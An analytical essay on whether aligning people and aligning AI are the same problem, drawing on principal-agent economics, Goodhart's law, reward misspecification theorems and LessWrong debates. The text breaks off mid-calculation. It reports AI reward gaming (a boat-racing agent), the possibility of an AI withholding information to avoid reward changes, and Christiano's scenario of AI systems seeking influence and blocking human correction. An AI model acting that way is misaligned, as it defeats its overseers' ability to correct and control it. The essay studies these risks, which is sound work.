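# Human Alignment and AI Alignment: Whether They Are Separate Research Problems, and Who Works on Aligning People

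## What "human alignment" means and how the question arose

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the ends their designers or users intend. For example, someone who tells an AI assistant to clear Friday's calendar wants it to move the meetings and send the other attendees a polite note, not simply delete the meetings. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea back to 1960, when Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". A research field now works on this problem, which raises the question of whether anyone studies how to make people pursue good ends.

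"Human alignment" is a loose name for the problem of getting people and organisations to act for good ends. A hospital solves a small part of this problem when it gets its surgeons to wash their hands between patients by training them, publishing infection rates and reprimanding those who don't.

Economists, lawyers and managers have worked on problems like the hospital's for generations, mostly without using the word "alignment", and their terms apply to machines as well as people. A principal delegates a task to an agent, which carries it out with aims or information of its own. For example, a homeowner hires a roofer, who knows much better than the homeowner whether the old tiles would have lasted another ten years. An incentive is a reward or penalty that makes an action more or less attractive, so a roofer paid by the day has an incentive to work slowly. A norm is a shared rule about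 acceptable behaviour that people uphold through their reactions, such as objecting when someone pushes to the front of a queue. An institution is a lasting set of formal or informal rules that structures how people deal with one another, such as the small claims court where the homeowner can sue the roofer if the new roof leaks.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies the principal–agent framework to AI and traces misalignment to objectives, information and principals. In the roofer's case, these might be a wish for a bigger bill, private knowledge about the tiles, and a disagreement between two co-owners over how the roof should look. LaCroix asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to align it. One could ask the same about a company or a ministry.

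AI alignment, in its usual sense, concerns the ends people *intend*, while human alignment concerns *good* ends. In an October 2025 talk, *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI), defined alignment broadly as ensuring that AI systems do what humans want. An AI system that helps a fraudster commit fraud meets that definition. Shen and colleagues list six possible targets for alignment: a user's literal instructions, intentions, preferences, desires, interests and values. They note that intentions may be harmful. They choose values, meaning that the AI does what people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it. This narrows the gap between the two problems, but a person or organisation with its own aims still has to choose the values.

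### Where the phrase comes from

One source of the phrase is LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. On 6 December 2022 Jordan Arel, who reported having studied AI safety for less than 100 hours, posted *AI Safety in a Vulnerable World* there and asked for feedback. Arel last edited the definition of the site's "Human Alignment" tag 27 minutes later. *Human Alignment* (Arel, 2022) defines the term as "a state of humanity in which most or all of humanity systematically cooperates" to reach outcomes that leave everyone better off, or in which people "at a minimum are prevented from pursuing negative sum outcomes". The state must also be able to last forever. This definition is far more demanding than the hospital's kind of human alignment because it applies to the whole species. It is looser in one respect, because a population that avoids such outcomes only under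 compulsion would qualify.

Arel started from the difference between AI alignment and AI safety. As Arel understood the terms, AI alignment means getting AI to do what people want without harmful side effects, and AI safety means keeping AI from harming or destroying humanity. Suppose several world powers each have an advanced AI that obeys perfectly, and each power orders its AI to destroy the enemy and protect its own citizens. If attack is easier than defence, every AI destroys its targets, none saves its own side, and everyone dies, even though no AI is misaligned.

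The "vulnerable world" in Arel's title comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. His main illustration is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make, but physics might have allowed an easier method.

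Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing forbidden things, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. Many actors are self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

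Arel's preferred solution is to change people's motives, an approach Bostrom had already examined as "preference modification". He found it weak wherever a technology puts mass destruction within reach of ordinary individuals. Suppose such a technology would devastate civilisation once some number of willing people (the "apocalyptic residual") had it, and nobody knows whether that number is one, a thousand or a million. Bostrom suggests spreading the probability roughly evenly across orders of magnitude. Halving the residual then helps only if the true number falls between the group's old size and its new one, and a factor of two covers only log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3 of an order of magnitude. That is a tenth of the range if the uncertainty spans three orders of magnitude, and a twentieth if it spans six. Bostrom himself estimates that halving the group might cut this kind of risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

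In his analysis, making ordinary people more altruistic would not help much more. He imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some share of a year's income, but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. A saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world. If doubling people's altruism raised that threshold to 2 per cent, it would avert disaster only if the saving fell between those two figures.

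Screening people or changing their attitudes can reduce the risk more when few people hold the dangerous capability. If only specialists in one type of biology lab can use a new technology, screening applicants to those labs more closely significantly reduces the risk for a few years, long enough to prepare other defences. If only a handful of states have the capability, a change in the attitudes of even a few of them could matter a great deal. Bostrom's example is two rivals who come to regard each other as Finland and Sweden do. This seems to me the most useful part of the paper for anyone interested in aligning people, because there are also few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

 

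Arel considered two remedies. The first, suggested by Bostrom, is surveillance so thorough that nobody can prepare an act of mass destruction unseen. In Bostrom's sketch, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones while software watches for suspicious activity. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Arel called such surveillance alignment by force and noted that many people find it unpalatable. The second remedy is enough moral progress that nobody wants to kill or is willing to gamble with everyone's survival. Arel thought that AI of mild to moderate ability might make this more feasible than Bostrom allowed, but did not work out a mechanism in the post.

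A commenter objected that in a world of several powerful agents, each would do better by bargaining than by fighting, so the likely result is a settlement rather than mass death. Arel answered that most agents are not fully rational, as the continuing danger of nuclear war shows, and that a lone fanatic would not bargain at all. Both points can be true, because bargaining is a promising way to handle a few rival states or companies but would do little to stop someone who wants the catastrophe.

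In a separate LessWrong discussion, a participant asked whether human misalignment is a significant and imminent threat, pointing to deep social divisions, susceptibility to manipulation and a failure to act together in the common interest. One commenter replied that humans have always been misaligned and are probably less so now than at almost any time in history, so anyone who sees a new existential threat has to say what has changed. The commenter suggested that one change is the growing damage a small group can do, most obviously with engineered pandemics. The first participant added that AI lets individuals act on a large scale without having to recruit or persuade other people, who used to exert some restraint. I think this second change is the stronger response to the objection that humans have always been misaligned.

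 A tyrant of the past needed soldiers and clerks, and some of them could refuse.

Other writers have reached the same worry in different ways. The forum post *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* argues that the real danger is humans using power "stupidly, selfishly or both". The essay *ASI existential risk*, from April 2025, goes further, arguing that much alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to dangerous technologies. Bastian Rieck, in *I Don’t Understand AI Alignment* (2024), doubts that machines can adopt human values when humans "are not aligned among each other". His concern is disagreement rather than bad conduct, and the two are separate problems because decent people can disagree about issues such as euthanasia, while people who agree can still behave badly.

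### Three other uses of similar words

In machine learning, "human alignment" usually means fitting a model to people. *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which developers collect large sets of people's judgements and then train or fine-tune a model on them. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, by Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), uses a similar definition, making AI systems act in line with observed human behaviour, but argues against the practice. The people in these studies supply the data, and nobody tries to improve their conduct. Shen and colleagues point out that people prefer some things that harm them. A model that matches people's preferences will match those too.

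"Bidirectional" alignment does call for people to change. Shen and colleagues reviewed over 400 papers, mostly from January 2019 to January 2024, and proposed a framework that covers both aligning AI to humans and aligning humans to AI. The latter means helping people to understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI systems. A nurse who learns when to distrust a diagnostic tool has become better aligned to AI in this sense, whatever her motives. *Co-Alignment* (2025) reports a 46 per cent gain in "synergy" when both sides adapt during a shared task, but the experiments used surrogates instead of human subjects, so they are weak evidence about how people would behave. The paper also concedes that AI systems which shape human behaviour raise ethical questions. *The message hidden within the pattern* (2026) treats such shaping as a fault, the "reverse alignment problem", in which people become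 more machine-like so that machines can fit them more easily.

The use most likely to cause confusion comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that alignment is largely a human problem because training depends on human judgement at every stage, from choosing data to auditing the finished system. They write about people as supervisors of AI and name five bottlenecks in that supervision. Related work by the institute's researchers adds detail on these bottlenecks.

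Biased and context-sensitive judgement is the most familiar difficulty. Irrelevant alternatives and stray numbers sway people's choices, and Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues warn in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that the same distortions contaminate the feedback that trains commercial AI systems. Plural and contested values leave no single fixed target to train toward, because values differ between people and cultures and change over time. Limited attention and throughput matter because AI systems produce far more than anyone can read. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda gives the example of an auditor who must stay alert for the rare bad action in a stream of almost entirely harmless ones. Limited counterfactual reasoning makes it hard for a supervisor to judge what an AI did, because the supervisor needs to work out what would have happened had it done something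 else. Expertise-limited verification arises when the work is beyond the judge's expertise, as when a rater cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run.

An obvious remedy is to give the supervisors AI assistance. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 safety-related questions. Unaided panels of three raters were right 62.5 per cent of the time and the AI model 65.3 per cent, but they erred on different questions, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 78 per cent. In one arm of the study, raters saw up to three candidate answers from a model, each with a short rationale. On the questions that the model got wrong, where a human check was most valuable, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. The comparison was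 observational, so the assistance may not account for the whole drop. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the average alone would not have revealed the problem.

Better supervision of this kind would make human judgement more accurate, but it would not make the people in charge use that judgement well. A company with superb raters could still train a model for a bad purpose. Voudouris and colleagues touch on this problem in passing when they observe that AI systems lack the social norms and institutional structures that "make delegation to human agents tolerably safe". People have devised methods to make such delegation safer, and now apply them to those who build AI. These methods include norms and codes of conduct, the selection and education of powerful people, boards and whistleblower protections inside companies, laws, audits and public ratings, agreements among rivals, and the redesign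 of institutions alongside AI systems.

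## What aligning people and aligning AI have in common

The case for treating human alignment and AI alignment as one problem rests on delegation. People hand tasks to other people, and now to AI systems, because they lack the time or skill to do them all, and they then have to get good work out of someone or something they can't fully watch. *Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines* (Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues, 2024), a tutorial for machine-learning researchers, traces alignment problems to delegation and notes that they are neither new nor unique to AI. Technical papers now make the same connection. For example, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the principal–agent problem as closely related to the problem of specifying a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour.

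### The principal–agent model

The model starts with two parties whose aims differ, such as the homeowner and the roofer. If the homeowner could see everything the roofer saw, and a court could check it, a contract could pay only for good work. The roofer would then do good work out of self-interest, even though the two want different things.

The trouble comes from what the parties can't observe or can't prove. The homeowner can't see whether the roofer fixes every tile or every second one, a problem economists call hidden action or moral hazard. Before signing, the homeowner can't tell a careful roofer from a careless one, a problem they call hidden information or adverse selection. Both parties also know some things that neither could prove to a judge.

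LaCroix finds a counterpart in AI to each difficulty. Developers cannot fully observe how a system learns and operates, they deploy models whose inner workings they cannot read, and they struggle to verify the output as systems grow. Unequal information can cause failures even between parties who want the same thing, because an agent acting on different facts may do something the principal would have vetoed.

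*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes economists' solution to one version of the problem. The principal sells the whole project to the agent for a lump sum, so the agent keeps all the returns and has every reason to make the best decisions. This works if the agent has enough money and doesn't mind risk, which rules out most employees.

The last element of the model is an incomplete contract. A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, and nobody can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The parties surely don't mean the buyer to pay for rotten peas, or the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, but the promise omits these exceptions.

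Contracts have gaps because people fail to foresee events, drafting costs money, courts can't verify some facts, and the parties may prefer to renegotiate when they know more. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Designers overlook circumstances, run short of engineering time, want behaviour that no known technique can teach, or plan to revise the reward later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

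### Rewarding the wrong behaviour

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a well-known 1975 management article, describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were underpaid but not when they were overpaid, so new employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The company's pay rises worked no better. Outstanding workers got 5 per cent, nearly everyone else got 4, and the grossly negligent got 3, but anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the entire 4 or 5 per cent, so the company got good attendance.

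Another of Kerr's cases comes from Broward County, Florida, where psychiatrists earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. Of 598 such proceedings in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. The fees rewarded findings of incapacity, but the figure doesn't show how much they affected the verdicts. Most people who reach such a hearing may be incapacitated, and Kerr offers no comparison with a county that pays a flat fee.

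Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, object that some of these reward systems make more sense than they seem to, because organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals. Kerr acknowledges that some people who set rewards are hypocrites and get the behaviour they want. An AI company that praised caution but paid its staff for fast releases might be making a mistake, or it might value speed more than it admits. Better incentive design would help only if the company were making a mistake.

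The insurance company's trouble illustrates Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Complaints may have been a fair guide to errors until the staff had a reason to avoid complaints. AI developers run into the same problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount how OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, expecting it to race. Instead, the system scored highly by circling a group of targets and never finished the course.

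Experts make such errors even when the stakes are obvious. Hadfield and colleagues cite a study in which Knox and others tested reward functions from published research on self-driving. Nine papers gave enough detail for the test, and none of their reward functions required safer driving than a drunk American teenager's. Even the strictest would have scored driving above not driving for a system that crashed 2,000 times as often as the teenager.

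A principal who knows that a measure is incomplete can tie less pay to it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect such pay to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the test covers.

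In the model, a worker divides effort between task 1, which the employer can measure, and task 2, which the employer can't. The wage is αx + β, where x is measured performance, β is fixed pay and α is the bonus rate. If both tasks get some effort, the best bonus rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly extra effort on a task becomes more burdensome, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task adds to the burden of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and the noise in the measurement is σ². When the tasks compete for the worker's attention, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus is smaller, possibly even negative. A larger bonus makes sense when working on one task makes the other easier.

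Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result is that the best bonus for a measurable task can be zero, even for a worker who is indifferent to risk. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The contractor will put in a certain amount of effort without extra pay and doesn't mind how to divide it, so on a fixed wage the contractor will divide it as the homeowner wishes. Any bonus for speed, however small, draws all the effort to speed and makes the job worthless.

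Some evidence from business fits this theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Franchisees own the long-term value of their restaurants, so they have a reason to protect it, but a hired manager with a large sales bonus might let the restaurant deteriorate. Electronics firms tended to use their own salespeople instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. These patterns are correlations, and other differences between the arrangements may explain part of them.

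Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the lesson for AI with a self-driving car, which needs to arrive quickly and also accommodate other drivers. Courtesy is much harder to reward than speed, so the car's designers may have to weaken the reward for speed to keep it from overwhelming the unreliable reward for courtesy.

### A worked example

Suppose 10 units of a resource can be divided between two uses, a and b. The true value of a division is √a + √b, so each extra unit given to a use adds less than the one before. But the agent's reward counts only √a. At the start, each use has 2 units and the other 6 are unused.

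| Stage | a | b | Reward (√a) | True value (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with 6 units idle | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Agent puts the idle units into a | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| Agent strips b to feed a | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Best split | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |

The reward rises throughout the agent's work, but true value first grows by half and then falls by a quarter from its peak. When the agent starts to strip b, each small amount moved from b to a removes about twice as much value from b as it adds to a. The agent has no reason to choose the best split, because that split earns less reward than either of the agent's own moves.

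For an AI system, *a* might be the time people spend watching videos and *b* the quality of what they watch. The system first fills unused space on the page with recommendations, which people like, and later replaces good videos with addictive ones. For a manager whose bonus depends on this year's sales, *a* is the sales budget and *b* is maintenance. The manager first spends idle money on selling, which helps the company, and then stops servicing the machines. The same arithmetic applies to both. Either scheme would look successful in a short trial because the gains come first.

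Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the robot's reward depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Under certain conditions, optimising any such fixed reward eventually pushes the true value to the person below any given level.

The theorem's assumptions do a lot of work:

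- True value rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited, so the robot can't keep raising one attribute without lowering another.
- The reward omits at least one attribute and never changes.
- The robot optimises completely, pushing the reward towards its maximum or, if there is no maximum, upwards without limit.
- Pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level of value u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Diminishing returns are the usual reason.
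- An omitted attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.

The worked example fails the last condition because b stops at zero, which leaves the final value of 3.16 above the starting value of 2.83. With logarithms in place of the square roots, the loss has no limit. The value ln a + ln b starts at 1.39, rises to 2.77 when the idle units go into a, and drops below its starting point once b falls under about 0.42. At b = 0.01 it is −2.30. The harm from an incomplete objective therefore depends heavily on how bad the neglected thing can get. For example, failing to service a lorry's brakes can kill people, while failing to clean an office makes it unpleasant.

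Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulate a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Whichever two they include in the reward, true value eventually falls below its starting level. This outcome follows from the model's assumptions, so it illustrates the theorem but isn't evidence about real platforms. Hadfield and colleagues draw a political conclusion from the result: further optimisation harms people whose interests the objective omits, as well as failing to benefit them. It therefore matters a great deal who chooses the measure.

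Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two fixes. The first is to keep the omitted attributes constant. In the worked example, b would stay at 2 and true value would stop at 4.24, close to the best possible. This is hard in practice because a designer who forgot an attribute can't easily tell the robot to protect it.

The second fix is to keep changing the objective. When a reaches 8, the principal could start rewarding b instead, and true value would climb to 4.47 as the agent moved units back to b. The principal would then have to change the reward again to keep the agent from stripping a. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated revision brings steady improvement if the agent doesn't waste resources, if the reward always targets the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, and if the world changes slowly compared with the principal's reactions. A company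 that reviews its bonuses once a year uses a slow version of this method.

### How law and culture fill the gaps

Human contracts have gaps too, yet most of them work tolerably. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. The room is clear during training, but later someone puts a vase in the robot's path. The reward function doesn't mention vases, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker paid by the box will walk around it, even though the worker's contract doesn't mention vases either.

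Law and custom add implied terms to a worker's written contract, such as not smashing the customer's belongings. A worker who ignores these terms may have to pay damages, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. Both sides know this when they sign, so they can accept an incomplete agreement without much fear. The implied terms also protect the worker, who wouldn't be expected to finish the job if the employer had locked the door.

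Unlike the worker, the AI systems Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had in mind couldn't work out which actions a community would condemn, and gave no weight to that condemnation when choosing what to do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted systems that could do both. They rejected programming in a fixed set of norms because norms depend too much on context. For example, if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, breaking the vase may be fine, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods.

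That was in 2018, and language models have since learned a great deal about norms from human writing. A current model will readily advise walking around the vase, so much of the first gap has closed. The second gap is harder to judge, because both people and machines can know that others would object without being moved by the objection.

### Misalignment as a coordination problem

LaCroix takes the shared model further than anyone else discussed here, treating AI misalignment as a special case of the coordination problems among agents with different goals and information. On this definition, an alignment problem can arise whenever a person delegates a task to an AI system and either the system's objective differs from the person's true objective or the two have unequal information. LaCroix's three causes of misalignment (objectives, information and principals) are separate axes.

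Predictive policing involves all three. The stated goal is to reduce crime, but the system is built to predict where crime will occur. It learns from arrest records, which partly reflect where the police have been. Heavily policed districts produce more arrests, so the system sends more officers there, and they make still more arrests. Residents can't inspect the system or correct its data, and they may want different things from it than the police department does. Fixing a problem on one axis can also worsen a problem on another. For example, consulting more residents would bring in neglected interests but make it harder to write a single objective.

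LaCroix also proposes a scaling hypothesis, that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread into more settings and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, had a narrow task that was easy to formalise and few people with a direct stake in it, but a general-purpose chatbot has neither advantage. LaCroix presents the hypothesis as a structural claim, not a theorem, and the comparison makes it plausible but doesn't test it.

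Human alignment becomes relevant on the axis of principals. A developer is the principal of its AI system, but it is also in some sense an agent of its customers and the public, with its own aims and information. Even if a model does what its developer wants, the developer may serve everyone else badly. LaCroix concludes that alignment requires continuing governance and that engineering alone can't solve it.

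### How much the shared model proves

Two problems can share a form and still need different remedies. The same equation describes a weight bouncing on a spring and a current oscillating in a circuit, but oil that reduces friction in the first would not reduce resistance in the second. Each remedy for the principal–agent problem relies on particular facts about the agent, so each needs checking separately.

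Incentive pay relies on self-interest. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), AI agents arguably lack the self-interest that bonuses and share options exploit, and giving it to them could make alignment worse. The paper adds that an AI agent may fail at an unfamiliar task because it lacks competence, which a bonus would not fix. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) argues that a principal who wants to change an AI agent's incentives must either understand what motivates it or assume that it responds to human-style rewards.

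The fixed wage works in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model because people do some work, and do it as asked, without a bonus. A system that learns only from reward learns nothing when every action earns the same reward. Language models are a less clear case because earlier training has already given them habits. A developer might do better to leave some of those habits alone than to reward a poor measure.

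Selling the project to the agent applies least well to AI. A person who buys a business takes on the owner's financial interest in its profit. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that the equivalent for a robot would be to give it the true human utility function, a complete account of what people value, but if anyone could do that, there would be no alignment problem.

The two mathematical results also differ in what is scarce. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model it is the worker's attention, so a second worker can help, and they recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem it is the world's resources, so a robot with unlimited attention would still take resources from whatever its reward omitted, and would probably do it faster.

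Revising the objective carries over better from people to AI. However, managers lobby against changes to their bonuses and hide facts that would prompt those changes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that an advanced AI system might likewise withhold information if it predicted that people were about to change its reward.

Researchers disagree about how much the economics of agency can teach people working on AI. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described AI systems that learn to seek influence and game every standard until people lose control for good. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that this fear doesn't fit the large literature on agency failures. One critic responded that human agents also betray their principals when they can get away with it, so Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals being able to stop the AI systems.

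Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson concluded in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that the economists' findings don't transfer easily to AI. The models rarely include an agent more intelligent than its principal, and their results are brittle. The models' usual measure of damage, "agency rents", is also too narrow to capture the scenarios that worry AI researchers. These limits weaken Hanson's reassurance, but they also mean that nobody can cite the economics as proof that delegating to advanced AI will end in disaster.

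## What sets the two problems apart

The economics of delegation does not settle whether AI alignment is a new kind of problem or an old one with higher stakes. Alex Flint, an AI alignment researcher, addresses that question in a LessWrong essay comparing aligning AI with aligning governments, markets, companies and personal habits.

For Flint, aligning an intelligent system means changing something lasting in it so that its later behaviour serves what one really values. A founder does this by rewriting a company's promotion rules. A person does it by learning to turn off the lights when leaving a room, a habit that will also save electricity in every later house. Getting a haircut doesn't count, because it doesn't change whatever produces a person's behaviour.

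A commenter objected that some of Flint's examples weren't alignment. The commenter called learning to develop products in quick cycles a gain in capability, because it helps a company reach almost any goal, good or bad. Alignment, in the commenter's view, makes unwanted goals harder to reach relative to the goals the person in charge wants. Flint largely agreed, but added that clarity about goals tends to improve both capability and alignment. The distinction matters for aligning people because a lot of management advice makes organisations more effective without making their goals better.

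### Differences of degree

Flint begins with the scale of the risk. Many countries and companies have drifted from their founders' goals without ending life on Earth, but a misaligned AI might end it. Flint considers several explanations for this difference.

One difference between the two problems is speed. Institutions can't move much faster than people, because they rely on their members for much of their thinking. A badly designed ministry rarely gets out of control overnight, and if it does, another human institution can usually step in. An AI system might carry out its plans long before people have worked out what they want from it. Flint regards this as a difference of degree. If it were the main difference, most work on AI alignment would also apply to governments and economies, only less urgently, and Flint allows that this may be so.

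The opportunity to correct mistakes also differs, but only in degree. Founders usually clarify a company's mission as it grows, which protects them from Goodhart's law, whereas an AI could develop too fast for such corrections. But a company can also grow too fast for its founders to correct it, and people sometimes stay in a job long after it has stopped serving the purpose they took it for. Flint expects any successful approach to AI to let people keep adjusting the AI's goals, much as they adjust a government.

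Flint considers races between developers a symptom of a deeper difference between AI and people. Engineers can tinker with AI in ways that nobody can tinker with a human mind, so a small lead today could become a large one, and rivals hurry to get it. Flint attributes the danger to the widening gap between how fast AI improves and how fast people learn, and compares this to designing a board game for players who finish before the designer can learn anything from watching them.

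Self-modification was a central worry in early writing on AI safety because an AI that can rewrite itself might not keep the goals its makers gave it. Flint considers it less important than those writers did. The US Constitution includes a procedure for amending it, and that procedure can also be amended. People could also reshape their own minds more than they do, but they seem averse to it, and Flint suspects this aversion makes self-modification look stranger than it is.

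Of the differences, Flint is least certain about the lack of shared concepts. Engineers can misread a colleague's specification, but a person and an AI may have much less in common than two people do. Asked whether this is the central difference, Flint answers "quite possibly", because nobody has settled what values are or where they come from.

The last possible difference Flint considers is that an AI designer can build from scratch, choosing every part before switching the system on, while a reformer has to change a society that is already running without breaking it. However, the founder of an organization can choose its legal structure and pay scheme before hiring anyone, and the delegates who drafted the US Constitution in 1787 had some of the same freedom, although neither could design the minds of the people involved. Machine learning falls in between, because its systems start with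 more structure than something built from scratch but less than a society.

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) go further and find a "deeper equivalence" between paying a human agent and designing an AI's goals. Employers use incentives because they can't reprogram a worker's dislike of hard work. Programmers face similar limits when they have to work around old software or a rigid code library. But parents, religions and military leaders do change what people want, not just their incentives.

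Flint concludes that AI alignment stands out because it requires precision. A government can set up a fair court without reducing ethics to its elements, and people can form habits without a theory of knowledge, but Flint thinks an AI engineer needs an account of agency, knowledge and value exact enough to build with. Flint hopes this practical pressure will advance philosophy, just as work on steam engines led to the laws of thermodynamics.

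That conclusion fits the theory Flint wanted better than it fits current practice. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), developers mainly train a model on people's preferences between answers, or on feedback generated from a list of written principles. Neither method requires an exact definition of value, and a list of principles is more like a professional code of conduct than like thermodynamics. Precision may yet prove necessary for systems whose work people can't check, but for now it is more clearly a difference between the two fields' ambitions than between the problems themselves.

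### How developers build AI

In another LessWrong discussion, someone proposed that the field should study the alignment of systems in general, since a person, company or government with godlike abilities might be as dangerous as an AI. Paul Christiano appears to have written the main reply against this. That attribution is based partly on a remark in the same discussion, where a commenter making similar arguments says they are not aligned with anyone in the way people want AI to be aligned with them, except perhaps "Paul Christiano".

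The reply attributes much of the difficulty to how people might build AI, especially by searching for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that performs well in tests. Such a search can find a system that behaves well for the wrong reasons. Job applicants also try to look good in interviews, but an employer doesn't create an applicant by trying millions of variations and keeping the one that interviews best.

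Much of the hope for alignment is also specific to AI. A commenter in a third discussion listed some advantages AI has over institutions. Researchers can look inside an AI system more easily than inside the brains of an institution's staff. They can also copy the system to test it, which they can't do with an institution like the US Federal Reserve, and adjust it through a long series of small, calculated changes.

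Yet the same commenter thought the Federal Reserve was much better aligned than an equally capable AI would be. The Fed pursues maximum employment and stable prices within legal and ethical bounds, with occasional failures. If an AI could take over its work and behave as well, people would say that someone had solved AI alignment. A fair comparison therefore has to hold power constant. Today's chatbots may be easier to correct than today's central banks, but they have much less power.

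Christiano's apparent reply grants that institutions could in principle escape human control, but rates the risk much lower than for AI. Institutions tend to be weak when their interests conflict with those their members and constituents share. For example, a company that turned against all its staff and customers would struggle to find anyone to carry out its orders. The reply describes aligning institutions as interesting and important, but treats the difference in stakes as large enough to be a difference in kind.

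This reassurance depends on institutions needing people, and Christiano has described a future in which they mostly don't. In a podcast interview on AI risk with Filan (2021), he accepted the comparison between a misaligned AI and a bad employee, but imagined ten such employees for every human. People would then struggle to take the work back, because nobody else could do it as efficiently and because the AI systems could stop them. He also expected that, by default, AI would be running most of the militaries that mattered.

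Christiano's default picture of how this would end was a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing comes of them, and can't discover whom to hold accountable. He didn't think it would usually end in open revolt. A company staffed by such AI systems could act against the public without asking any human employee to help. Institutions seem to pose a modest risk while people do the work, but that risk would grow as AI replaced those people.

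### The argument from power

An AI engineer who posts on LessWrong as RogerDearnaley argues that the two problems differ because of power. People aren't aligned with one another, he says, and they don't need to be. When their abilities are roughly equal, a decent salary will usually secure their cooperation, and competent law enforcement is there as a backup. But he thinks an agent much more capable than everyone else is safe only if it cares solely about what other people want, a standard that would require a human to be far more selfless than a saint.

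A little arithmetic shows why both protections weaken together. Suppose an employee earns a wage w for honest work and could instead steal something worth G. The theft fails with probability p, in which case the thief pays a penalty F. A purely selfish employee stays honest if

w > (1 − p)G − pF.

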